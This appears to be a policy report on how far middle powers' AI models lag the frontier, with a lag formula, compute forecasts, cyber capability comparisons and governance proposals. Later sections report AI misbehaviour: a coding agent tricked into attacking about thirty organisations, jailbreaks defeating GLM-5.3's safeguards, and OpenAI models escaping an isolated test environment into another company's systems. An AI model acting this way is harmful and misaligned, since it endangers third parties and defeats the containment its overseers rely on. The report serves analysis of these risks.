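A simple formula shows how much lag a shortage of compute should cause. It comes from no published source and is only illustrative.

Suppose a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods. Frontier training compute grows by a factor g each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor a each year. The frontier's "effective compute" therefore grows by g × a a year. A follower trains with C when the frontier trains with F, and it learns new methods d years late, so its effective compute is smaller than the frontier's by a factor of (F/C) × aᵈ. The lag L is the number of years the frontier took to grow by that factor:

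(g × a)ᴸ = (F/C) × aᵈ

Taking logarithms gives

L = [ln(F/C) + d × ln a] / ln(g × a)

The growth rates come from published estimates. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a range of four to six. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast methods improve. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year (2^(12/8)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrived at about threefold from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, finds somewhat higher rates than earlier work but broadly agrees with it.

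With cautious values of g = 4, a = 2.8 and a half-year delay in learning methods, a tenfold shortfall in compute produces a lag of (2.30 + 0.51) / 2.42, or about 1.2 years. The table gives the lag under other assumptions.

| Shortfall in training compute | g = 4, a = 2.8, d = 0.5 | g = 5, a = 3, d = 0.5 | g = 2.5, a = 3, d = 0.5 | g = 5, a = 20, d = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.2 years | 1.1 years | 1.4 years | 0.5 years |
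| 100 times | 2.1 years | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 1.0 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.1 years | 2.8 years | 3.7 years | 1.5 years |

The second set uses current rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November. These rates give almost the same result as the older ones. Because the formula uses logarithms, each tenfold increase in the shortfall adds about a year to the lag under the first two sets.

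The last column is based on a faster rate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the usual threefold rate is the wrong one for a follower because it measures how fast pretraining methods improved, mostly before 2023. A follower needs to know how fast the compute required to match an existing model falls once others have shown that the capability is possible and how to get it. MIRI took models from 2023 to 2025, found those that had reached each score with the least compute so far, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and 60-fold by another. MIRI expects about 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. Followers made many of these models, so the rate already includes the time they took to learn, and d can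 be zero.

### Comparing the formula with the measured lags

The next table compares each model's compute with that of a frontier run of the same date. The frontier figure is 10²⁷ FLOP for mid-2026, adjusted for other dates by a factor of five per year.

| Model | Shortfall | Formula with a = 3 | Formula with a = 20 | Measured lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 50 times | 20 months | 10 months | 3–4 months |
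| Mistral Large 4 | 100 times | 23 months | 12 months | 8–13 months |
| K2 Think V2 | 80 times | 22 months | 11 months | About 14 months |
| Motif 3 | About 700 times | 31 months | 17 months | 5–9 months |
| Sarvam 105B | 800 times | 32 months | 17 months | 18 months or more |
| Apertus 70B | 40 times | 19 months | 10 months | About 24 months |

If methods improve at the usual rate, the formula predicts much longer lags than most of these developers have had. It does not fit K3 at all, because a four-month lag would require Moonshot's methods to be more than two years ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which is implausible.

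MIRI's rate fits much better. It comes close for Mistral, the UAE and India, though six cases with rough inputs aren't enough to confirm it. It still overestimates the lag for K3 and Motif 3 and underestimates it for Apertus, whose lag fits the usual rate if the Swiss team was about a year and a half behind on methods. Apparently, a good team can halve the lag its compute implies, and an inexperienced one can double it.

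Published methods and distillation probably explain most of the difference between the two rates. A leading lab pays for the failed experiments, and followers then read the paper or study the model's outputs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which a lab jumps ahead with a new kind of training, others work out how, and the gap closes until the next jump. OpenAI's first reasoning model led the open models for 8.5 months before DeepSeek matched it. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

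The autumn of 2026 offered a partial test of how much distillation matters. American labs tightened their defences against it, and Chinese labs released no flagship model for about two months. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) writes that many observers took the gap as an admission that Chinese labs relied on distillation, and that K3.1 Pro was the clearest counterexample. K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than that, because it builds on K3 and Moonshot may have collected useful training data before the defences improved. A new model pretrained from scratch after the summer would be a better test.

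The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights were released, and 133 days behind on Epoch AI's index at its launch eleven days earlier. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests, which is close to the formula's result for K3 using MIRI's rate. The agreement could be a coincidence, but it suggests that public tests, which developers can practise for, understate Moonshot's true lag by about half. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 beat Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They also note that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after it finished training, and that Anthropic may have held Mythos for about 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Every lag here is some months longer when measured against the models that labs run in house.

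The frontier figure could also be too high, because leading labs' best models do not always come from their largest training runs. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used only 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. If the best models of January 2026 still used about as much compute as GPT-5, MIRI's rate implies a six-month lag for K2.5, close to its measured lag of just under six months.

### Why a country can fall further behind while building more

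The formula treats the shortfall as fixed, but it changes every year. If national compute grows by a factor of h each year, then each year the shortfall grows by a factor of g/h and the lag grows by ln(g/h) / ln(g × a).

With g = 5 and a = 3, a country that expands its training runs 2.5-fold a year, as fast as the world's new chip capacity, falls behind by another three months each year. A country that buys one cluster and never enlarges it falls behind by seven months a year. With MIRI's rate, the figures are about two and four months. Only a country that expands its training runs as fast as the frontier keeps a constant lag. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training rises 3.5-fold a year, so to keep pace, a programme that spent $3.5 billion on training in its first year would need $12 billion in the second and $43 billion in the third. It also reports that total spending on compute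 grows at a similar rate, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Mistral's history fits this pattern. Its Large 2 model was three and a half months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index in July 2024, and its Medium 3.5 was 16 months behind in April 2026. Mistral therefore fell behind by about seven months a year, the rate the formula gives for a developer whose compute never grew. Its compute did grow in that time, so other factors contributed. Medium 3.5 is not Mistral's largest kind of model, and Mistral was slow to adopt reasoning training. Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, Epoch AI's frontier score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training.

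Slower growth at the frontier would lengthen the lag for a given shortfall. If g fell from 5 to 2.5, a hundredfold shortfall would correspond to a lag of 2.6 years instead of 1.9, because a slower-growing frontier would have passed the follower's level longer ago. The lag would lengthen gradually, since the frontier's past growth was fast, and each month of lag would represent less progress. A slowdown would help a government that kept buying chips at its old pace, because its shortfall would shrink, but would hurt one that stopped investing in response.

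Growth in frontier training compute is fairly likely to slow. Epoch AI expects the top labs to use a much larger share of the world's AI chips within a few years, after which their compute growth will depend on how fast factories can make more. Part of the growth so far has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that their length has increased 1.4-fold a year and will reach the practical limit of nine months around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless labs make up the difference with more chips.

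### Published forecasts

*Europe 2031*, a scenario about the continent's future in AI, includes the most detailed forecast of where computing power will be located. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that global AI data centre capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. It assumes that annual growth slows from 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the supply of EUV machines, which print advanced chips, is limited. The regional shares come from the project's own database of announced sites.

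| Region | Share now | 2031, current policies | 2031, ambitious European policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe | About 5% | Slightly above 5% | 15% |
| China | About 11% | About 15% | About 13–14% |
| Rest of the world, without the United States | Not given | About 11% | Slightly lower |
| United States | Not given | Just under 70% | About 60% |

Under current policies, Europe's capacity would grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to about 21, but its share would barely move. That share would peak at 8% in 2028, when projects now under way open. France would hold 37% of the European total, helped by gigawatt-scale sites. The database counts announced projects, some of which will never open, and may miss unannounced ones.

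These shares are based on where data centres are located. American companies would own many of them, and the ambitious policy explicitly makes Europe more attractive to those companies. Still, the forecast gives some idea of how much more computing power could help Europe catch up. The United States would have about 14 times as much computing power as Europe under current policies, and about four times as much under the ambitious policy. If each side gave the same fraction to its best developer, that change would shorten Europe's lag by three to six months at today's growth rates. This is a modest gain from tripling Europe's share, although the extra chips would also run models for millions of users.

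Europe is much closer to the United States in total data centre capacity than in AI capacity, so buildings and electricity are not what it lacks most. The consultancy BCG (2026) counts 12 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in the EU at the end of 2025, against more than 50 in the United States.

Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 how many developers would stay near the largest training runs. In its median case, the biggest cluster of 2030 costs $200 billion, and 11 notable models that year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A cluster a tenth that size would cost about $20 billion, several times what Korea or Japan has committed in public money. In the conservative case, investment stalls at $30 billion for the largest cluster, and several middle powers could afford a tenth of that. But it also assumes only three models a year near the top, since few companies would keep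 paying. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* reports that the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Most forecasts of when models will catch up concern open-weight models, usually Chinese ones. In *Prediction*, Dborin used a chart of the gap on the Artificial Analysis index to predict that a frontier-level open model would come out on 3 December 2026. Raschka's measurement from that same day was 93 days. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models take half as long to catch up in each successive era, which would imply two or three months in the next one. That trend has only three points, and Epoch AI's averages show no such improvement, with a lag of three months in an earlier calculation and four since January 2026.

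Nathan Lambert has been more cautious. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he puts the historical gap between open and closed models at 6 to 18 months and finds it remarkable that open labs have kept it so stable on small budgets. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he says closed labs could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. If he is right, a national model with few users would lose ground even with enough chips.

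The closest thing to a dated forecast for a middle power building its own frontier model is Leicht's estimate of two years from the project's launch, though Leicht does not expect the project to happen.

### AI that speeds up the leaders' research

All the growth rates above assume that people set the pace of research. If AI systems do more of the research, the leaders' methods could improve faster than a follower can learn them. For example, if the leaders made two years' progress in methods each year, their a would rise from 3 to 9. With a follower's a still at 3, the lag would grow by about three and a half months a year, even if the follower's compute grew as fast as the leaders'.

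Google DeepMind gave two different accounts in the autumn of 2026 of how much AI was speeding up its progress. In October, Decrypt reported, the lab said that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to extra compute and investment. In an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The October account deserves more weight because only it included numbers. However, it described an earlier period, so the two accounts could both be true if the effect had only just begun to matter.

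Public measurements up to September showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 that month, compared with 165.8 predicted by a straight line fitted to earlier reasoning models. Individual work does look faster. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. A July paper for Epoch AI by Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could run into limits, because somebody has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

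A follower could share some of the gain by renting the leaders' agents or downloading Chinese ones. That helps only if the leaders sell their best research tools, and if AI research accelerated, the labs would have a strong commercial reason to keep those tools to themselves. An acceleration in which they did so is the most likely way for a lag of months to become one that a follower cannot close by spending more.

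### An end to open releases, and limits on chips

A halt to open-weight releases would hurt even countries that train their own models, because they learn from the published methods and use the released models as teacher models. In the formula, a halt would move a follower from MIRI's rate towards the usual rate, and at a hundredfold compute shortfall the lag would grow from one year to nearly two. The change would take a year or two to show, as teams used up what they had already learned.

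Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict its companies' future models, for example if somebody used one to attack Chinese interests. Moonshot and its rivals could also withhold their weights to protect their sales, although Beijing has publicly backed open models. The chance that the best Chinese developers stop publishing their strongest weights before the end of 2029 seems to be about one in four.

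*Europe 2031* assumes that factories already make AI chips at close to full capacity, so any chips Europe gets would otherwise go to someone else. A shortage would slow the frontier, but it would probably delay national clusters more, because the leading labs have signed supply contracts years ahead and can outbid most governments. It would be worse for a country if the US refused to license chip exports to it, since its compute would stop growing while everyone else's continued to grow.

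### Ranges and probabilities

By the end of 2029, Japan's Noetra site should be running, and some European gigafactories may be too. A frontier run at that date would use 18 times as much compute as a 90-day run on Noetra's machines if frontier compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and 200 times as much if it grows fivefold. At MIRI's rate, those gaps imply a lag of 9 to 14 months. Five full-sized gigafactories, if they could train one model together, would face a gap of 3 to 35 times and a lag of about 4 to 9 months. That estimate is consistent with the position of Meta and SpaceXAI, which each have money and chips comparable to a coalition's and were about six months behind in August.

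The table gives judgemental odds for how models trained from scratch will perform on public tests at the end of 2029. The coalition column applies only if several countries start a joint project with at least $100 billion by the end of 2027. The chance of that is about 4%, because governments have so far committed only a small fraction of that sum, and have done so separately.

| Lag behind the best public model | Best model from any single middle power | Model from a well-funded coalition |
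| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3 months | 5% | 20% |
| 3 to 6 months | 15% | 30% |
| 6 to 12 months | 35% | 30% |
| 1 to 2 years | 30% | 15% |
| More than 2 years | 15% | 5% |

The median forecast is a lag of about 11 months for the best single country and six for a coalition. These forecasts include a one-in-four chance that open releases stop and a similar chance that AI-driven research visibly widens the gap. Without either, the single-country median would be about nine months. For every row, the lag is likely to be several months longer on private tests and on long tasks such as attacks on real networks.

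The single-country column describes whichever country does best. That is most likely to be South Korea, France or Japan, because each either has a team that has trained a large model or is paying for one. A country that starts in 2027 without such a team should expect its first model to be one and a half to two and a half years behind, and its second to be closer only if the same people train it.

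## What the lag means for security and governance

A lag of 11 months, the median forecast for the best single middle power, is no handicap for a canton translating its documents, but it is a serious one wherever an opponent can use a better model. *Against Comparative Advantage* identifies two such areas: national security, and markets in which a slightly better product takes most of the sales. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* adds the ordinary work of government. Regulators will have to process filings, legal challenges and public comments that AI systems write in bulk, and an office with weaker AI than the senders may not keep up.

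### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and two colleagues cross the speed of progress with the frontier premium, the best systems' lead over cheap alternatives, to get four scenarios for middle powers. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap, and the names of the other three suggest these places:

| | Cheap models stay close | Cheap models fall far behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
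| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can copy. Performance depends on huge amounts of computing power, the labs have learned to block distillation, and American export controls hold. Washington then has a motive and the means to ration access. The Carnegie group advises middle powers to control something that the frontier supply chain needs, or to create some other mutual dependence, so that a cut-off would hurt the United States too. The research group Forethought suggests a more cooperative version, in which allies help the United States beat China in return for continued access, but concedes that the promise of access would be hard to enforce.

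If the table places the other scenarios correctly, the advice follows fairly directly. Under Tiered Access, a country has time to negotiate for a place in the top tier, and losing that place does less damage each month. In Transform or Die, almost everyone can get good models but economies must reorganise quickly, so governments should fund adoption before model training. The priority is the same in Adopt for Advantage, but less urgent.

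Winter-Levy and colleagues think control of a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every scenario. When the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open and hedge against the worst outcomes. They also warn that waiting for certainty has drawbacks, and give the example of Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

For general tasks, late 2026 looks most like Transform or Die, because the frontier is moving fast and open-weight models are three to five months behind on public tests. For hacking, the June order briefly produced a Chokepoint World. A national model seems to add little in any of the four scenarios. If the gap between open-weight and frontier models is small, a ministry can download something better than the national model, and if the gap is large, the national model is also far behind the frontier.

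### Is a second-best model worth having?

Leicht uses the lag to argue against fast following. If Washington tightly rations the best systems, and those systems decide economic and military contests, a model a few months behind is no help. If Washington does not ration them, importing is cheaper than building. Leicht also expects following to get harder when it matters most, because outsiders cannot distil or even observe a model that only American agencies may use. The lag estimates support this, since an end to open releases could nearly double a follower's lag.

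*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the strongest case for national models like "BritGPT", though its author had earlier worked on the British government taskforce that rejected "BritGPT" as a poor use of public money. A state-backed lab would maintain a fallback that is always available, rather than compete with the American labs. Companies and security services could adapt the fallback with their own data. It would also improve the country's bargaining position, since a customer with a decent alternative can refuse a bad deal.

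The essay uses steel as its historical example. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against steelmaking, and in 1981 it called the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI programmes, because the best steelworks did not need several times as much capital every year to stay the best.

Leicht's two cases leave out many situations in between. Access can shrink gradually, through usage limits, slower service or stricter identity checks, or be cut off temporarily, as it was for 19 days in June. A fallback would help in such cases if it were better than a government's other options, which is hard to achieve.

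If American access and Chinese open-weight releases both stopped at the same time, a ministry that had already downloaded the best Chinese model would start about four months behind the frontier and fall another month behind every month. A national team 11 months behind would overtake that model after seven months if its lag stayed constant. If its lag grew by five months a year because it had fewer published models to learn from, overtaking would take a year. The chance of a double cut-off that long affecting a close American ally before the end of 2029 is perhaps 5–10%, which is a guess.

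The comparison changes for a ministry that will not use Chinese models. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that the uses that most need frontier AI are the ones where it is riskiest for governments to rely on China, partly because nobody can yet rule out behaviour that a developer has hidden in a model. The American open-weight models Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra were 11 and 14 months behind when they came out last summer, and a national model at the median lag would roughly match them. So the case for a national fallback is strongest in defence and intelligence, and fairly weak for schools and tax offices.

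In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht accepts a limited version of the idea, in which European allies could keep a developer like Mistral viable as a joint fallback. Leicht worries most that national champions will fail slowly. A government that has spent a few hundred million on one is tempted to wait another year, while pushing its civil servants and companies towards a worse product. For most European governments, a long contract with a shared developer looks like better value than a training run of their own.

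### How quickly hacking skills spread

Attackers can download models too, so a defender's lag matters relative to theirs. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model able to build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It limited access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September the Chinese company Z.ai had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with strong skills of the same kind. The paper is by employees of Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but tests by governments and by Epoch AI also find a gap of months.

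*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the fullest public method for measuring the lag. The institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against several simulated company networks. It then matched each open-weight model to the older closed model with the most similar results. The institute's American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made the same kind of comparison in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks.

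| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar skill | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier at that time | 6–7 months |

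UK AISI's earlier internal tests put the gap at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. The institute cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would make jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much difference a gap of months can make on a long task. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and GLM-5.2, a month older, stalled around step 11 on the same network. The evaluators gave K3 its first foothold in the network, which had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. But K3's safeguards did not block the attempt.

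Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test closer to real conditions. The developers of Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users, publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 these published fixes, and the model used them to find the flaws and build working attacks on six Firefox versions for about $1,000 each.

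Closed models do not keep these skills away from hostile states either. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations in 2025. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. But a company that runs a closed model can detect such a group and close its accounts, which it could not do if the group had downloaded the model.

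UK AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix the weaknesses that attackers will soon be able to find. On these figures, they have four to seven months. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) agrees with what he takes to be the view of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), that governments can no longer keep these capabilities from attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski are less alarmed, because the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which an organisation can fix without AI. Middle powers can also share the work. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that they are stronger together.

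### Open releases matter more than national training

A lag of one to three years delays the spread of dangerous skills to more states. If the best middle-power developers take 11 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's skills, they will do so between spring and autumn 2027, and newcomers will follow between late 2027 and late 2028. The best developers could match them sooner, since Mistral has already claimed the lead among open models in defensive security, but Large 4's low general score makes that claim doubtful. Either way, GLM-5.3 came first, and any government could download it.

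Downloading an open model is also far cheaper than training one. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Pretraining Apertus, a much weaker model, cost about $12 million in computing alone. An open release also makes a capability available to every government and criminal group, rather than only to the government running a national programme.

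At the median lag, a country's national model would be weaker at hacking than models that criminals can get for free. A ministry that wants AI to defend its networks should therefore use the best American system it can get and keep a current open-weight model in reserve.

National training would become the main route for proliferation if Chinese labs stopped publishing their models. It also adds to proliferation whenever a national lab publishes a model stronger than the open models already available. UK AISI notes that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the weights can often undo the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

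Even without such changes, the safeguards on leading open models are weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's protections in 64–100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, which covered offensive hacking and biology that could aid weapons work.

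Sovereign developers have mostly focused on other risks. The Swiss team's rules for Apertus's training data protect privacy and copyright but would do little to stop someone from misusing a more capable model. In Korea's contest, safety is one of several subjects in a set of tests worth 15 of 100 points. Mistral went furthest by letting outsiders test Large 4 for three weeks before publishing the weights.

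A government that wanted stronger safeguards could run its model only on its own servers, where it could monitor use and withdraw the model. That would give up the openness that makes Apertus attractive to other countries. The government would also need to contain its models during testing. In July, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards got out of a test environment that the company thought was isolated and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment, and say that any organisation can practise it without owning a frontier model.

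### Which models cross the EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of models below this threshold have lighter duties, mainly concerning documentation and copyright. The Commission can apply the stricter rules to one of these models if it judges the model capable enough.

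The estimates from earlier sections put these models on either side of the line:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| Large 4 (Mistral, France) | 1–2 × 10²⁵ | On or above |
| Command A (Cohere, Canada) | About 7 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| K2 Think V2 (MBZUAI, UAE) | About 6 × 10²⁴ | Below |
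| Motif 3 (Motif, South Korea) | 1–3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom, South Korea) | About 2 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | About 0.7 × 10²⁴ | Below |

Most of these figures cover only pretraining, but the Act also counts later training, so a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning could be closer to the threshold than it appears. Even so, Large 4 is probably the only middle-power model in the table that exceeds it. That will change if Japan or Korea trains at the scale of its planned cluster, where a single run could use a hundred times the threshold amount of compute.

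The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is a poor guide to how capable a follower's model is, as the contrast between Motif 3 and Apertus shows. It also exempts more capable models each year. If methods keep improving as fast as Moonshot's did between K2 and K3, a developer could train a model as good as K3 below the threshold by spring 2027, and K3 can already complete a simulated network attack. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would cover such models, but it would also impose the full duties on Apertus, whose developers designed it to be easy to audit. Designating models by their test results would be more accurate, but the Commission would need enough testers to do it quickly.

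### Agreements while few countries can train

An agreement to limit the largest training runs needs few signatories as long as few countries can carry them out. The United States has sites that can do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, China probably has enough chips to assemble such a site, and the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus will be about big enough. If their plans hold, Japan will have this capacity in 2028 and the EU around the end of 2029, and Korea could do such a run in six months. So the number of governments that would have to sign could rise from three to six within about three years.

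A limit that also covered models like K3 would need many more participants. K3's pretraining used the equivalent of 3,300 to 10,000 H100s for three months. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, Mistral's data centres and India's subsidised pool each have that many chips.

Over time, the first kind of agreement turns into the second. If better methods cut the compute needed to match a known capability by a factor a each year, the time until a run of 10²⁵ FLOP can match the frontier of mid-2026 is

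t = ln(10²⁷ / 10²⁵) / ln a

At MIRI's 20-fold rate for followers, t is 1.5 years, and at the usual threefold rate it is 4.2 years. An agreement among two or three governments could therefore keep the skills of 2026's best models scarce until between the end of 2027 and 2030. After that, the agreement would need a lower threshold and more members. It would fail much sooner if a signatory let its companies publish their weights.

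Middle powers have good reason to want such limits before the leaders pull away. In a model from the American research organisation RAND, AI capability, deployment and reinvestment can, under certain conditions, reinforce one another until followers can no longer catch up. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* reaches a similar conclusion for a world without international coordination, once AI has automated most of AI research. Both results depend on feedback that public data do not yet show.

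### What a pause would do to the gap

Calls to slow AI development grew louder in the autumn of 2026. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) starts from the fact that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the technology. Chinese officials have objected to these calls, but *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) finds that China's technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, are sceptical of a slowdown but do not reject it.

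A pause by American labs alone would mainly help Chinese ones. At their present pace, Chinese developers would catch up on public tests in three to five months and in hacking skills in six or seven. A six-month pause would therefore need China's participation, but hardly anyone else's.

If both countries paused, middle powers would gain more slowly. By the formula used for the lag, a developer that has a hundredth of the leaders' training compute and enlarges its runs 2.5-fold a year would match a frozen frontier in 14 months at MIRI's rate and 27 months at the usual rate. Any pause of more than about a year would therefore require middle powers to join, or the countries that control chip exports to restrict middle powers' chip supply.

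During a pause, the measured lag would overstate the leaders' advantage. After six months, a developer that kept its usual pace would still be 11 months behind, because its newest model would match one that the leaders had 11 months before. But the leaders' models would not have improved for the last six of those months, so their advantage would be down to five months' worth of progress. The developer could lose some of that gain when the pause ended if the leading labs had stopped only their large training runs and continued their research, because they would restart with half a year of untried improvements.

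### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026, the UK government published Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

None of those four subjects limits training, so the compact would leave the gap between countries much as it is. That may make it easier for Beijing and Washington to sign. Disclosure could help middle powers a lot, because other governments know least about the leaders' unreleased models. A warning about a new hacking skill would give middle powers more time to prepare than if they learned of it at the public release.

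The G20 is a sensible place to negotiate. Its members include the United States, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, India and Saudi Arabia, and nearly every government that plans to train large models. The main exception is the United Arab Emirates, where American companies will run most of the computing power and American rules already apply to the chips. Independent checks will be harder to agree on. British and American government testers have already worked together on K3, but a compact would need China to let outsiders examine its models before release, or at least to accept the results of a test it did not run.
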